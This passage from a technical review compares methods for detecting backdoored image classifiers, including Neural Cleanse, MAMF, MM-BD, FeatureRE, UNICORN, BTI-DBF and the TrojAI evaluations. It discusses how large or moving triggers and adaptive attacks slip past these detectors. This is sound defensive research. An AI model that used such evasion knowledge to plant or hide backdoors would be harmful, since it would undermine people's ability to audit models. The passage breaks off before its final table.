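Wang and colleagues also tested the size assumption. On the traffic signs, they enlarged a white square from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%) without changing the defence's settings. The recovered norm grew with the planted square. Beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image, the norm was similar to those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2.

Neural Cleanse detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube faces, but only up to 18% on handwritten digits. Both limits are far higher than its reputation as a defence against small triggers suggests. However, the tests on traffic signs used plain white squares, which are about the simplest large triggers possible.

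*TABOR* (2019), which presents a competing method, reports much less favourable results for Neural Cleanse. It retested Neural Cleanse on the same traffic-sign dataset, using white squares from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels in two corners as triggers. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and raised a false alarm on a clean network.

The paper measures how well the recovered mask matches the planted trigger using precision, the share of the recovered mask that overlaps the trigger, and recall, the share of the trigger that the recovered mask covers. Both have the overlap as their numerator, so the recovered norm equals the planted norm times recall, divided by precision. For the 14×14 square in the top left corner, that is 196 × 0.281 / 0.561, or about 98. The other values in this table are calculated the same way.

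| Planted square | Planted norm | Recovered norm, top left | Recovered norm, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 36 | 49 | 145 |
| 8×8 | 64 | 79 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 100 | 72 | 79 |
| 12×12 | 144 | 100 | 112 |
| 14×14 | 196 | 98 | 138 |

In the top left corner, the area of the planted trigger grew more than fivefold, while the norm of the recovered trigger only doubled. This fits the idea that part of a large trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

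The first row shows a different problem, which the trigger's size can't explain. A 6×6 square has a norm of 36, yet the search returned triggers with norms of 49 in one corner and 145 in the other. If the planted square worked on nearly all images, the search missed a smaller solution.

The values are noisy and don't explain why Wang and colleagues detected squares up to 14×14 while *TABOR* reports frequent misses over the same range. The networks and settings were not identical, and each paper was promoting its own method. The exact limit of 19% is probably less reliable than the general finding that recovered norms rise with trigger size.

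### Sunglasses

White squares in a corner are convenient triggers for experiments, but an attacker who wants to fool a face-recognition camera is more likely to wear the trigger. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained a network on YouTube faces with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. The attack success rate was almost 100%, and the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered did not match the sunglasses in size, shape or colour.

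The repair results are stronger evidence that the defence failed than the mismatch, which isn't proof by itself because the recovered triggers for the Trojan networks looked wrong too. Veldanda and Garg gave the method the target class, so the anomaly test wasn't needed, and then retrained the network with the recovered trigger. The sunglasses still had an ASR of 38%. For a Post-it note on a traffic sign, a trigger that fits the assumptions of Neural Cleanse, the same procedure reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 12.4% without being given the target class.

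The size of the sunglasses probably doesn't explain the result. Wang and colleagues detected squares covering 39% of the image on the same face dataset, and sunglasses probably cover less than that. Veldanda and Garg also tested lipstick, a much smaller trigger, and the ASR after repair was still 28%, again with the target class given. For a photo filter that changes the whole image, the ASR after repair was 29%, and the method didn't need to be given the target class.

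Trigger area doesn't predict these results well. Unlike a white square, lipstick and sunglasses move with the face from image to image, but Neural Cleanse looks for one mask in one fixed position. That mask may have to cover several possible positions to work on 99% of the images, which would raise its norm. Veldanda and Garg didn't test this explanation.

### The smallest adversarial patch

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect computes adversarial patches, which were already familiar from research on untampered networks. An adversarial patch is a pattern, computed for a particular network, that makes the network assign almost any picture to a chosen class, even if the network has no backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask and pattern with this effect and makes the mask as small as possible.

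They suggest that Neural Cleanse rests on an unstated intuition that adversarial patches in clean networks are big, while backdoor triggers are small. The search can find a working trigger for any class of any network, so the only evidence of a backdoor is this difference in size.

On this reading, the patches for the clean classes determine how large a trigger the defender can detect. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their tests. They add that networks with more classes need larger patches for the clean ones, so larger triggers can be detected. Their limits of 18% with 10 classes, 19% with 43 and 39% with 1,283 support this only weakly, because the datasets differ in much more than the number of classes, and going from 10 to 43 classes made almost no difference.

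A clean class can also have an unusually small patch. If one person in a set of face photographs always wears the same distinctive glasses, a network trained on the set may learn to recognise that person by the glasses alone. The defender would then find a small trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a related case on CIFAR-10, where the trigger recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Pasting an airplane onto a picture is likely to make a network classify it as "airplane", whether or not the network has a backdoor.

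*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. In every backdoored model, the trigger recovered for the target class worked on more than 99% of images, but so did the triggers recovered for other classes and from a clean model. The paper concludes that the method can't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

However, Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes, which did differ. For a backdoor that blends a pattern over the picture, the target class's recovered mask had a norm of 575, about 19,600 below the comparison value for the other classes. The same gap in the clean model was about 7,500. Mask size was therefore somewhat informative, and even a blended trigger could leave a fairly small mask. But the large gap in the clean model shows how much natural patches can vary between classes.

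### When the search misses the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse can miss a large trigger for two reasons. The smallest trigger for the target class may be as large as those for the clean classes, so the size assumption is wrong. Or a much smaller trigger may exist, but the search may not find it. In both cases, the norm of the trigger it finds for the target class is similar to the norms for the clean classes, so the missed detection alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

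Several failures with small triggers suggest that Neural Cleanse's search for the trigger is at fault. Qiu and colleagues used triggers covering only 3.5% of the image and tested four networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse correctly judged both the clean and the backdoored version in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two other combinations and neither version in the remaining five.

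*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports a more drastic failure after compressing a network's weights to 8-bit integers, a common way to make networks run faster. Before compression, the target class had a norm of 215.6 and the median was 282.1. Afterwards, every class had a norm of 27.9. The paper attributes this to the coarse weights, which produce gradients that give the search little direction. A defender who also has the uncompressed weights would do better to scan those.

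Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, searched an ImageNet network with no planted backdoor for a trigger that would make it classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The trigger that Neural Cleanse found changed about 27,000 of the 50,176 pixels and worked on 28% of turtle pictures that the search had not used. The trigger from their own method changed 822 pixels and worked on 70%. When they kept only the 822 strongest changes in the Neural Cleanse trigger, its success rate fell to 22%.

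Nobody had planted a trigger, so a large planted trigger can't have caused the difference. Neural Cleanse missed a much smaller and more effective pattern.

The comparison in pixels exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, not the number of pixels it changes. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found that a large portion of its mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. If all 27,000 pixels had values that low, they would add at most 2,700 to that sum. The difference in success rates is harder to dismiss, since both searches had a target of 90% success on the images they used, and the smaller trigger worked far better on new images.

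Tao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the product m ⊙ t in the trigger formula. At each pixel, changing the pattern t alters the image in proportion to the mask value m, so when m is close to 0, the search gets little information about which colour would work better. Changing the mask alters the image in proportion to t − x, the difference between the pattern and the original image. If the colour is poor, raising the mask value doesn't help either. The search can settle on a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels when a few strong changes would work better.

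Their method removes the mask. It gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening, and the search penalises both directly. A smooth function that flattens at both ends converts each variable into a change between zero and the maximum, so most pixels can settle at no change while a few move close to the maximum.

They then applied both searches to four published networks backdoored with the WaNet warp. The original search gave anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, below the detection threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse missed all four backdoors. With the new search, the indices rose to between 2.25 and 3.15, and it detected all four. Tao and colleagues found that the networks had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. In these cases, the defence failed because of its original search, even though the trigger covered almost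 the entire image.

Four networks are a small sample, and a faint warp is very different from a solid patch over a quarter of the picture. The gain was also modest where the existing detector already worked well. On 300 TrojAI networks with polygon triggers, the new search raised a leading detector's accuracy by 2 percentage points, from close to 90%.

Better optimisation also shrinks the patches for the clean classes, as the turtle example shows, and this lowers the cut-off that a planted trigger must fall below to be detected. If a network responds only when most of a large solid trigger is present, even a perfect search will return a mask with a large norm. Catching such a backdoor requires a detector that compares something other than mask size.

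## Detecting a backdoored model without assuming a small trigger

Neural Cleanse requires every recovered trigger to work equally well and then compares their sizes. A defender can instead give every trial trigger the same size and compare how well they work. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to detect backdoors triggered by visible objects, such as a tennis ball or a pair of sunglasses.

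### Fixing the region and measuring success

The detector relies on two properties of visible triggers. An attacker who wants an object to look natural has to put it in a different place in each picture, so the network learns to respond to the object wherever it appears. The network also tends to respond when only part of the object is present. If both hold, a small square anywhere in the picture should be enough to activate the backdoor, even if the planted trigger is much larger. The defender proceeds as follows:

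1. Choose a source class s, a possible target class t and a width w.
2. Take the clean images of class s that the model classifies correctly, and reserve a w × w square in the same place in each.
3. Search for the pattern inside the square that gives class t the highest average probability.
4. Record the share of these images that the model now assigns to t. This is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction, or MAMF, written ρ(s, t, w).
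5. Repeat for several widths and average the results, then repeat for every ordered pair of classes.

The detection statistic is the highest average over all the pairs:

ρ* = max over (s, t) of [average of ρ(s, t, w) over the widths w]

If ρ* exceeds a threshold π, the defender declares the model backdoored and names the pair with the highest average as the source and target.

Xiang and colleagues used squares 8% to 22% as wide as the image. On a 32×32 image, these range from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels, or 0.9% to 4.8% of the area. Suppose the five squares move 50%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100% of the images from one class to another, for an average of 0.85. If the best pair of classes in a clean model reached 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, its average would be 0.27.

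The search is easier than the one in Neural Cleanse because the mask is fixed and solid. The defender has to find only the colours, and the search can't return a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

The square has to stay small because a larger one could let the search produce a passable bird or horse inside it, which would change a clean model's prediction too. For new datasets, Xiang and colleagues suggest stopping at the width where about half of the class pairs reach a modest MAMF, such as 0.4.

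The detector therefore still relies on something small activating the backdoor, but this can be a fragment or an imitation of the trigger. That is a much weaker assumption than that the trigger itself is small.

### Results on nine visible triggers

The experiments covered nine attacks on five datasets and five network designs. Xiang and colleagues hand-picked pictures in which the added objects looked plausible, such as a rainbow in the sky behind an airplane. They measured the attack success rate with the whole object and with only its central part.

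| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, whole trigger | ASR, cropped to 36% of its size | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 73.2% | missed |
| Butterfly | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 26.3% | detected |
| Rainbow | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 29.1% | missed |
| Bug and butterfly | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 60.2% | missed |
| Gas tank | CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 46.0% | missed |
| Marmot | CIFAR-100 | 92.0% | 69.0% | missed |
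| Tennis ball | Pet breeds | 84.0% | 62.0% | detected |
| Bullet holes | House numbers | 91.4% | 20.7% | missed |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 93.3% | 26.7% | missed |

The MAMF detector caught all nine backdoors and identified the right pair of classes each time. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the backdoored networks from their clean counterparts. However, that range comes from the results, and a defender with one unfamiliar model has to choose a threshold in advance.

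The cropping results only partly support the second property. A third of the rainbow or the sunglasses worked on fewer than 30% of the pictures, yet the detector still detected both backdoors, probably because the search can find a more effective pattern than the middle of the original object.

The comparison with Neural Cleanse is weak evidence about the effect of trigger size. In all nine attacks, the attacker poisoned images from a single class, while Neural Cleanse searches for one trigger that works on every class except the target. It caught the butterfly and the tennis ball only because those triggers also worked on classes the attacker hadn't poisoned. A single-class attack is realistic for visible triggers, since a rainbow looks odd behind a frog indoors. But because the attacks were single-class, Neural Cleanse might have missed the other seven even with small triggers.

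Xiang and colleagues also trained three networks in which the bug, butterfly or rainbow worked on all nine other classes, and their detector detected those too. Running Neural Cleanse on these networks would have been the fairer comparison, but they report results only for their own detector.

### Where the detector could fail

The first property doesn't hold for every attack. When Xiang and colleagues trained a network with the butterfly always in the bottom left corner, the ASR was 99.7% in that position. It fell to 47.8% when they moved the butterfly up one row of pixels, to 14.4% when they moved it right one column, and to 4.1% when they placed it at random.

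They present this as a weakness of the attack, and it is one for an attacker who has to hold an object in front of a camera, but an attacker who can edit the image file can easily place the trigger on the right pixels. Much of the research on patches uses a fixed corner, and a defender who searches only the top left corner might find nothing in a network that responds only to the bottom right. The detector did work from all four corners, but on a network trained with the butterfly in varying positions. Searching several positions would help, but it would take several times as much computation.

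That already takes a lot of computation. With K classes and L widths, the defender runs K(K − 1)L searches. For CIFAR-10, that is 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 searches, each making 100 passes over 200 images. The total is 9 million image passes, equivalent to 180 passes over the full training set. Xiang and colleagues trained the network itself for 200 passes. They note that fewer passes per search would have been enough.

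The number of ordered class pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. The face recognition network from the Neural Cleanse experiments has 1,283 classes, which gives about 1.6 million pairs. Searching each pair at five widths would take about 8.2 million searches, compared with 1,283 for Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that thousands of classes would require a more efficient version of their method.

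The detector also needs enough clean images. In tests with the bug, the gap between the clean and backdoored networks was clear with more than ten images per class. With fewer, it's easy to find a pattern that works on all of them, so a clean network starts to look backdoored. The defender should compensate by raising the threshold. The paper suggests lowering it, but this looks like a slip, because a lower threshold would produce even more false alarms.

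Two naturally similar classes can also cause a false alarm, since a small pattern may be enough to make the model mistake one for the other. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese and colleagues, describes a check for this called Ex-Ray, from a team at Purdue University. Given two classes, such as cats and dogs, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal neurons whose activations the defender can swap to make the model classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats. It then makes the same comparison between plain cats and cats with the suspicious trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger probably imitates a natural difference between the classes, and the defender dismisses it. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. The check doesn't depend on the trigger's area, so a defender could also use it after a MAMF search.

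### Comparing output margins

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor in the model's outputs without reconstructing the trigger. The margin of a class is its logit, the raw score from the last layer, minus the highest logit among the other classes.

MM-BD, a detector from the same research group as the MAMF, searches for the input that gives each class its largest possible margin. If g_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, it computes

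r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

The search covers all possible images, including ones that look like coloured noise, so the defender needs no clean pictures. The reasoning is that poisoned training makes the trigger override everything else in the picture. To do this, the trigger has to raise the target class's logit and lower the others by more than any natural feature would, which leaves the target class with an unusually large maximum margin.

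MM-BD runs one search per class, plus restarts from different starting images. It then fits a statistical distribution to all the margins except the largest and computes how likely a clean model would be to produce a margin as large as the excluded one. For example, if a clean class had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that margin, the chance that at least one of ten classes would reach it is about 1%. This is below the usual 5% cut-off, so the defender would flag the model.

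This statistic doesn't include trigger area, so unlike Neural Cleanse, the method has no trigger size above which it must fail. Size can still affect detection by changing how strongly the network learns the trigger. The margin should grow if a large patch gives the network a stronger signal, but the target class may not stand out if the trigger spreads its effect over many weak features.

A clean class can also have a large margin because it is easy to recognise. Class subspace orthogonalisation, which the same group proposed in 2025, addresses this. The defender uses a few clean images of a class to find the directions in the network's internal activations that represent its natural features, then searches for the largest margin while avoiding those directions. Only the target class should keep a large margin, because the trigger provides additional evidence for it.

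Suppose a distinctive clean class has a margin of 60 and the target class has a margin of 55, of which 25 comes from natural features and 30 from the trigger. The ordinary test would wrongly flag the clean class because its margin is larger. If the new search removes nine tenths of the natural part, the margins fall to 6 for the clean class and 32.5 for the target class. In a real network, the contributions from natural features and the trigger don't add up this neatly, and the defender again needs clean images. The method should help most when a trigger has only a weak effect, which may be true of faint overlays, even large ones.

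Another test needs much less computation because it uses only the weights of the last layer. Reese and colleagues describe work at the University of California San Diego that found that the weights leading to the target class tend to have an unusually large sum. This happens because features from every kind of picture must count towards the target class, whereas only features from a clean class's own pictures count towards that class. The defender adds up the weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If nine sums range from 4 to 6 and the tenth is 11, Q is 5/7, or 0.71, well above the usual critical value of about 0.47 for ten values.

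The test takes almost no time and does not depend on the trigger's area. However, the explanation for why it works assumes a trigger that works on all classes. A rainbow trigger that works only on images of airplanes might barely change the sums. The sums also vary between network designs, so the defender would ideally set the cut-off using other models known to be clean or backdoored.

### Starting from a few triggered images

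A defender may have images from an attack as well as the model. For example, if someone wearing green sunglasses gets past a face-recognition gate under another person's name, the operator has a photograph of the trigger. Defenders are more likely to find such images when the trigger is visible, because a person reviewing the footage can notice it.

Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, modify Neural Cleanse so that it doesn't assume a small trigger. Their method starts from an image that already carries the trigger, rather than from clean images. The model assigns this image to the target class, and the method measures how much the image must change for the model to assign it to each of the other classes. They expect the true class to need unusually little change, because most of the original object is still in the picture.

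Suppose the trigger makes the network classify a nine as a zero. A change that gets the answer "nine" only has to disable the trigger, while one that gets "four" also has to redraw the digit. If a larger trigger is harder to disable, the change needed for every class grows by about the same amount, and most of that increase cancels when the anomaly index subtracts the median. This would explain why trigger size matters less here than in Neural Cleanse, though the argument goes further than the one in the paper.

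The experiments used white squares of different sizes in the bottom right corner of 28×28 handwritten digits, with 3% of the data poisoned and 50 triggered images for each size.

| Square | Trigger area | Detected by Neural Cleanse | Detected by the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.1% | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 2×2 | 0.5% | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 3×3 | 1.1% | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 4×4 | 2.0% | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
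| 8×8 | 8.2% | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 16×16 | 32.7% | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

The contrast at the two largest sizes is striking, and a 16×16 square is among the largest solid triggers in any of these experiments. But the study is far too small to support Rah and Cho's claim that the method works "regardless of the backdoor trigger size". They used one simple dataset, one small network design, one pair of classes and one kind of trigger. The 50 cases for each size are images, so they don't show how the results would vary across separately trained networks. Rah and Cho also tested no triggers covering between 8% and 33% of the image, and Wang and colleagues had detected squares of up to 18% on handwritten digits with the original Neural Cleanse.

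A more serious gap is the lack of a false-alarm rate, since all the test images carried the trigger. The method might flag ordinary mistakes, because an untampered network that misreads a sloppy nine as a four would also need only a slight change to give the right answer. It might also flag a clean four that looks rather like a nine. Rah and Cho also leave the constant 1.4826 out of the anomaly index but keep the threshold at 2. This is equivalent to a threshold of about 1.35 in the original index, which makes both detections and false alarms more likely.

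The comparison is also uneven because Neural Cleanse has to find a backdoor without having seen the trigger, whereas the modified method needs triggered images from the start. It suits a defender who already has a suspicious image and wants to know whether a backdoor explains it.

BEAGLE, a forensic method presented in 2023, uses a few triggered images to look for backdoors in other models as well. It separates each image into a clean picture and a trigger, groups triggers of the same kind, and builds a scanner for each kind.

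For a trigger in a fixed position, the mask-and-pattern formula shows why separation is possible. If a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 across clean pictures, an overlay of opacity m reduces that deviation to 60 × (1 − m). The result is 48 under a 20% overlay and 0 under a solid patch, where every triggered picture has the same value.

With ten triggered images, a solid patch is therefore obvious. The overlay isn't, because a standard deviation estimated from ten images is typically off by about 24%, which is more than the 20% difference the defender is looking for. The defender then needs to test the separated trigger further. If the separation is correct, pasting the trigger onto other clean images should send them to the target class, and removing it from a triggered image should leave a natural-looking picture that receives a different label. The defender can only guess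 what a solid patch covered, but recovering the trigger matters more for scanning than recovering the original picture.

BEAGLE builds its scanner by replacing an existing inversion method's general assumptions about triggers with the properties of the triggers it has recovered. A general search favours the smallest mask that works, but a defender who has recovered several sunglasses triggers can direct the search towards solid shapes of about that size. Large triggers then pose no special problem, provided that the defender has examples of them. A scanner built from sunglasses triggers can't be expected to find a photo filter, and a defender facing a new kind of attack has no example to start from.

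### The TrojAI rounds

Most of these results come from researchers who tested their own detectors on networks they had backdoored themselves. In the TrojAI programme, a separate test team trained a total of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and competing research teams wrote the detectors. In each round, the research teams received labelled models for development, then submitted software that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on models the teams had never seen.

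In the early image rounds, the test team pasted a traffic sign onto a background such as a street scene. The triggers were either coloured polygons, placed on the sign or in the background, or "Instagram" filters that recoloured the whole picture. One model could have up to four triggers, and some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To make sure a network learned such a condition, the team also put the polygon on pictures of other classes and kept their correct labels.

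Reese and colleagues report results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds, of which seven involved images. The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The three columns show results for teams led by Purdue, the research institute SRI and Indiana University Bloomington.

| Image round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
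|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

In 15 of the 17 rounds, the best AUC was at least 0.91. The exceptions were the September 2022 image classification round, at 0.86, and a network traffic round, at 0.71. These are good results for hidden test models, but they overstate how well inversion works in general. The programme held 24 detection rounds, and Reese and colleagues present these 17 as the ones where inversion performed acceptably. The two perfect scores for game-playing agents apparently came from an SRI method that Reese and colleagues say doesn't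 explicitly invert a trigger.

In the first round, the teams also had 1,000 labelled training models, which a defender with a single downloaded model would lack. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, searches for compact triggers with few separate pieces, then passes their shape, colour and success rate to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Later rounds supplied fewer models, partly to encourage detectors that need fewer examples.

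Testing every class takes a long time, so the Purdue team's K-Arm spends more time on classes whose recovered trigger is already small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another inversion method. In one model, the target class's trigger was still larger than many others after five rounds of optimisation, but K-Arm kept working on it because it was shrinking quickly. A defender who had discarded the classes with the largest triggers after the first round would have missed the backdoor.

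The evidence on trigger size is mixed. In the September 2022 classification round, detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without an Instagram filter than on those with one. Reese and colleagues conclude that changing the whole image may be a worse way to avoid detection than making a small local change. That result pools 96 submissions from six teams, including some that examined the weights without searching for a trigger, so it isn't evidence that inversion handles large triggers well.

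In the August 2022 round on object detection, backdoor detectors were right 89.4% of the time when the largest share of the foreground object that the trigger could cover was below 0.06 (presumably 6%), and 78.1% of the time when it was higher. These figures suggest the opposite of the round's written conclusion, which is that bigger triggers tend to make detection easier. However, other settings also varied, and these models had to locate objects as well as name them. In February 2023, the best team's accuracy hardly changed with any property of the trigger apart from its effect on the model.

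Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion takes a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and that it can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target class or when a trigger resembles ordinary content. The Indiana team also showed that an attacker who plans for gradient-based inversion can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

They also write that inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, which can be true even of a trigger that covers many pixels.

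## Recovering the trigger in the model's feature space

A defender can judge a candidate trigger by its effect on the network's internal activations instead of by how many pixels it changes. FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN, which appeared between 2022 and 2024, all work this way. They were designed mainly for warps, photo filters and other triggers that the fixed mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse can't describe, but the idea might also help with large patches.

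### Why pixel area might stop mattering

A trigger succeeds when it raises the target class's score above all the others, and the last layer's weights determine how far the activations must shift to do this. Suppose the true class usually leads the target class by 8 points, and one activation adds 2 points to the target's score per unit. The trigger then has to raise that activation by more than 4 units. A 3×3 patch and a 16×16 patch can each do this in a network trained to recognise it. The larger patch has about 28 times the area, but both may shift the activations by about the same amount.

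*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of feature space. Any change to an image that moves its activations into this region produces the target class, even if the change looks nothing like the planted trigger. A defender therefore needs to find only one such change, which may be much smaller than the attacker's patch.

However, a patch over a quarter of the picture hides what was there, which changes the activations that represent the object. A larger patch could also disturb more activations, because they keep some information about position. In ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, the last convolutional layer turns a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 maps of 4×4 positions, or 8,192 activations. A 7×7-pixel corner patch fits within the area of one position, while a 16×16-pixel patch covers four. These boundaries aren't sharp, because each position also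 responds to pixels outside its own area.

### FeatureRE

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who developed Neural Cleanse.) They reason that because a trigger works regardless of what else is in the image, the activations that carry the backdoor should take similar values on every triggered image, while the other activations vary with the content.

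Imagine a network with three activations, the third of which carries the backdoor. Two clean pictures might give (2, 5, 0) and (7, 1, 1). With the trigger, they give (2, 5, 9) and (7, 1, 9). All triggered pictures lie on the plane where the third activation is 9. The general form is

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

Here a is the list of activations, m marks the ones that carry the backdoor, and t holds their values. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, though strictly it is the intersection of several hyperplanes when m marks more than one activation. They tested the idea on ResNet18 networks with six kinds of backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activations in the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor, while clean images did not.

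To search for H, the defender splits the network into A, which turns an image into activations at the last convolutional layer, and B, which turns those activations into class scores. A small image-to-image network F stands in for the unknown trigger. For each suspected target class y, the search adjusts F and m to minimise the average over clean images x of

ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t), y)

where t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)). In other words, the search takes a clean image's activations, overwrites the marked ones with the values that F typically produces, and checks whether the network now answers y. It also applies three limits:

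- The mean squared difference between F(x) and x should be at most 0.15, after the usual rescaling of pixel values.
- The marked activations should have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across the altered images, which keeps them close to H.
- The mask m should cover at most 5% of the activations, or about 410 of the 8,192.

The defender flags the model if overwriting the activations makes it classify more than 80% of the images as class y. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this rule does not compare the sizes of the triggers recovered for different classes. The method needs ten clean images per class, and its accuracy fell sharply with fewer.

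For each attack on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 networks, so random guessing would identify 50% of them correctly. When the trigger was a 3×3 yellow patch, FeatureRE classified 98% of the networks correctly, and K-Arm, which searches for a mask in pixel space, classified 100%. FeatureRE did much better than K-Arm on the other three attacks, scoring 93% against 50% for a photo filter, 93% against 73% for the WaNet warp, and 95% against 55% for IAD, which generates a different trigger for each image.

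FeatureRE's average accuracy also depended on the layer, falling from 94.75% at the last convolutional layer to 86.5% at the ninth. An attack designed to counter FeatureRE reduced its accuracy to 65%, but also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%.

### UNICORN

The same team followed with a more general definition of a trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, allow the mask and pattern to lie in a space other than the pixels:

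x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the one in Neural Cleanse.

For example, suppose φ stores a picture as its average colour plus each pixel's difference from that average. If the trigger is a filter that gives every picture the same yellow tint, it changes all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, but in the new space it changes only the three numbers for the average colour.

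The defender doesn't know the right φ, so the search learns it, using one network for φ and another for its inverse. For each class y, it adjusts both networks, m and t to make the altered images receive the label y, under these limits:

- Converting an image and converting it back should change it by less than 0.01.
- The mask should cover less than 10% of the new space.
- The structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and altered images should exceed 0.85. This score compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.
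- The backdoor should work independently of the rest of the picture.

To enforce the last limit, the search selects up to 10% of the activations, takes their values from a triggered image, and takes the rest from a different clean image. The network should still classify the combination as y with a loss below 0.5, or a probability above about 61%. In a test on a planted patch, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time when the remaining activations were replaced with those of 100 random clean images.

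The defender flags the model if a recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images for any class. Like FeatureRE, UNICORN needs ten clean images per class. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

Wang and colleagues tested nine network designs and eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average. This isn't a detection rate, because a flexible search might find an equally successful trigger in a clean network. They measured detection for three of the attacks, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 networks for each:

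| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| "1977" photo filter | 52.5% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| WaNet warp | 67.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

UNICORN again had no advantage on the patch. The success rates also suggest that it would miss some backdoors under the 90% rule, because the recovered trigger scored below 90% in 5 of the 88 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The five included an attack that blended a picture over ImageNet photographs, at 87.75%, and one that used a pattern of stripes, at 85.5%.

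The feature-space limit helped UNICORN a lot. In one set of tests, its recovered triggers worked on 94.3% of images with the limit and 64.6% without it. But when Wang and colleagues added the same limit to Neural Cleanse, accuracy against the photo filter rose only from 52.5% to 55.0%. Neural Cleanse can still only paste a fixed pattern, which can't reproduce a filter. It can already reproduce a solid patch, so UNICORN's extra flexibility may be less useful against solid patches.

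### BTI-DBF

FeatureRE and UNICORN have to consider each possible target class separately. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting with the defender's set of correctly labelled clean images. Its method, BTI-DBF, finds the features that the network needs to classify these images and treats the rest as suspicious.

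In the first step, the defender looks for a mask m over the activations that minimises the average of

ℓ(B(A(x) ⊙ m), y) − ℓ(B(A(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

where y is now the true class. The features inside the mask should give the right answer, and those outside it should give a wrong one.

In the second step, the defender trains a generator G to add a possible trigger to each image. It minimises

‖(A(x) − A(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(A(x) − A(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

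subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ. The generator should leave the benign features alone and change the suspicious ones as much as it can, without altering the picture by more than τ. The defender then classifies the generated images and takes the most common answer as the target class.

BTI-DBF used 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) as clean data and took about 60 seconds per network. UNICORN took more than 20 times as long.

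Xu and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks for each attack on CIFAR-10, ran each method five times per network, and counted how often it named the right target class:

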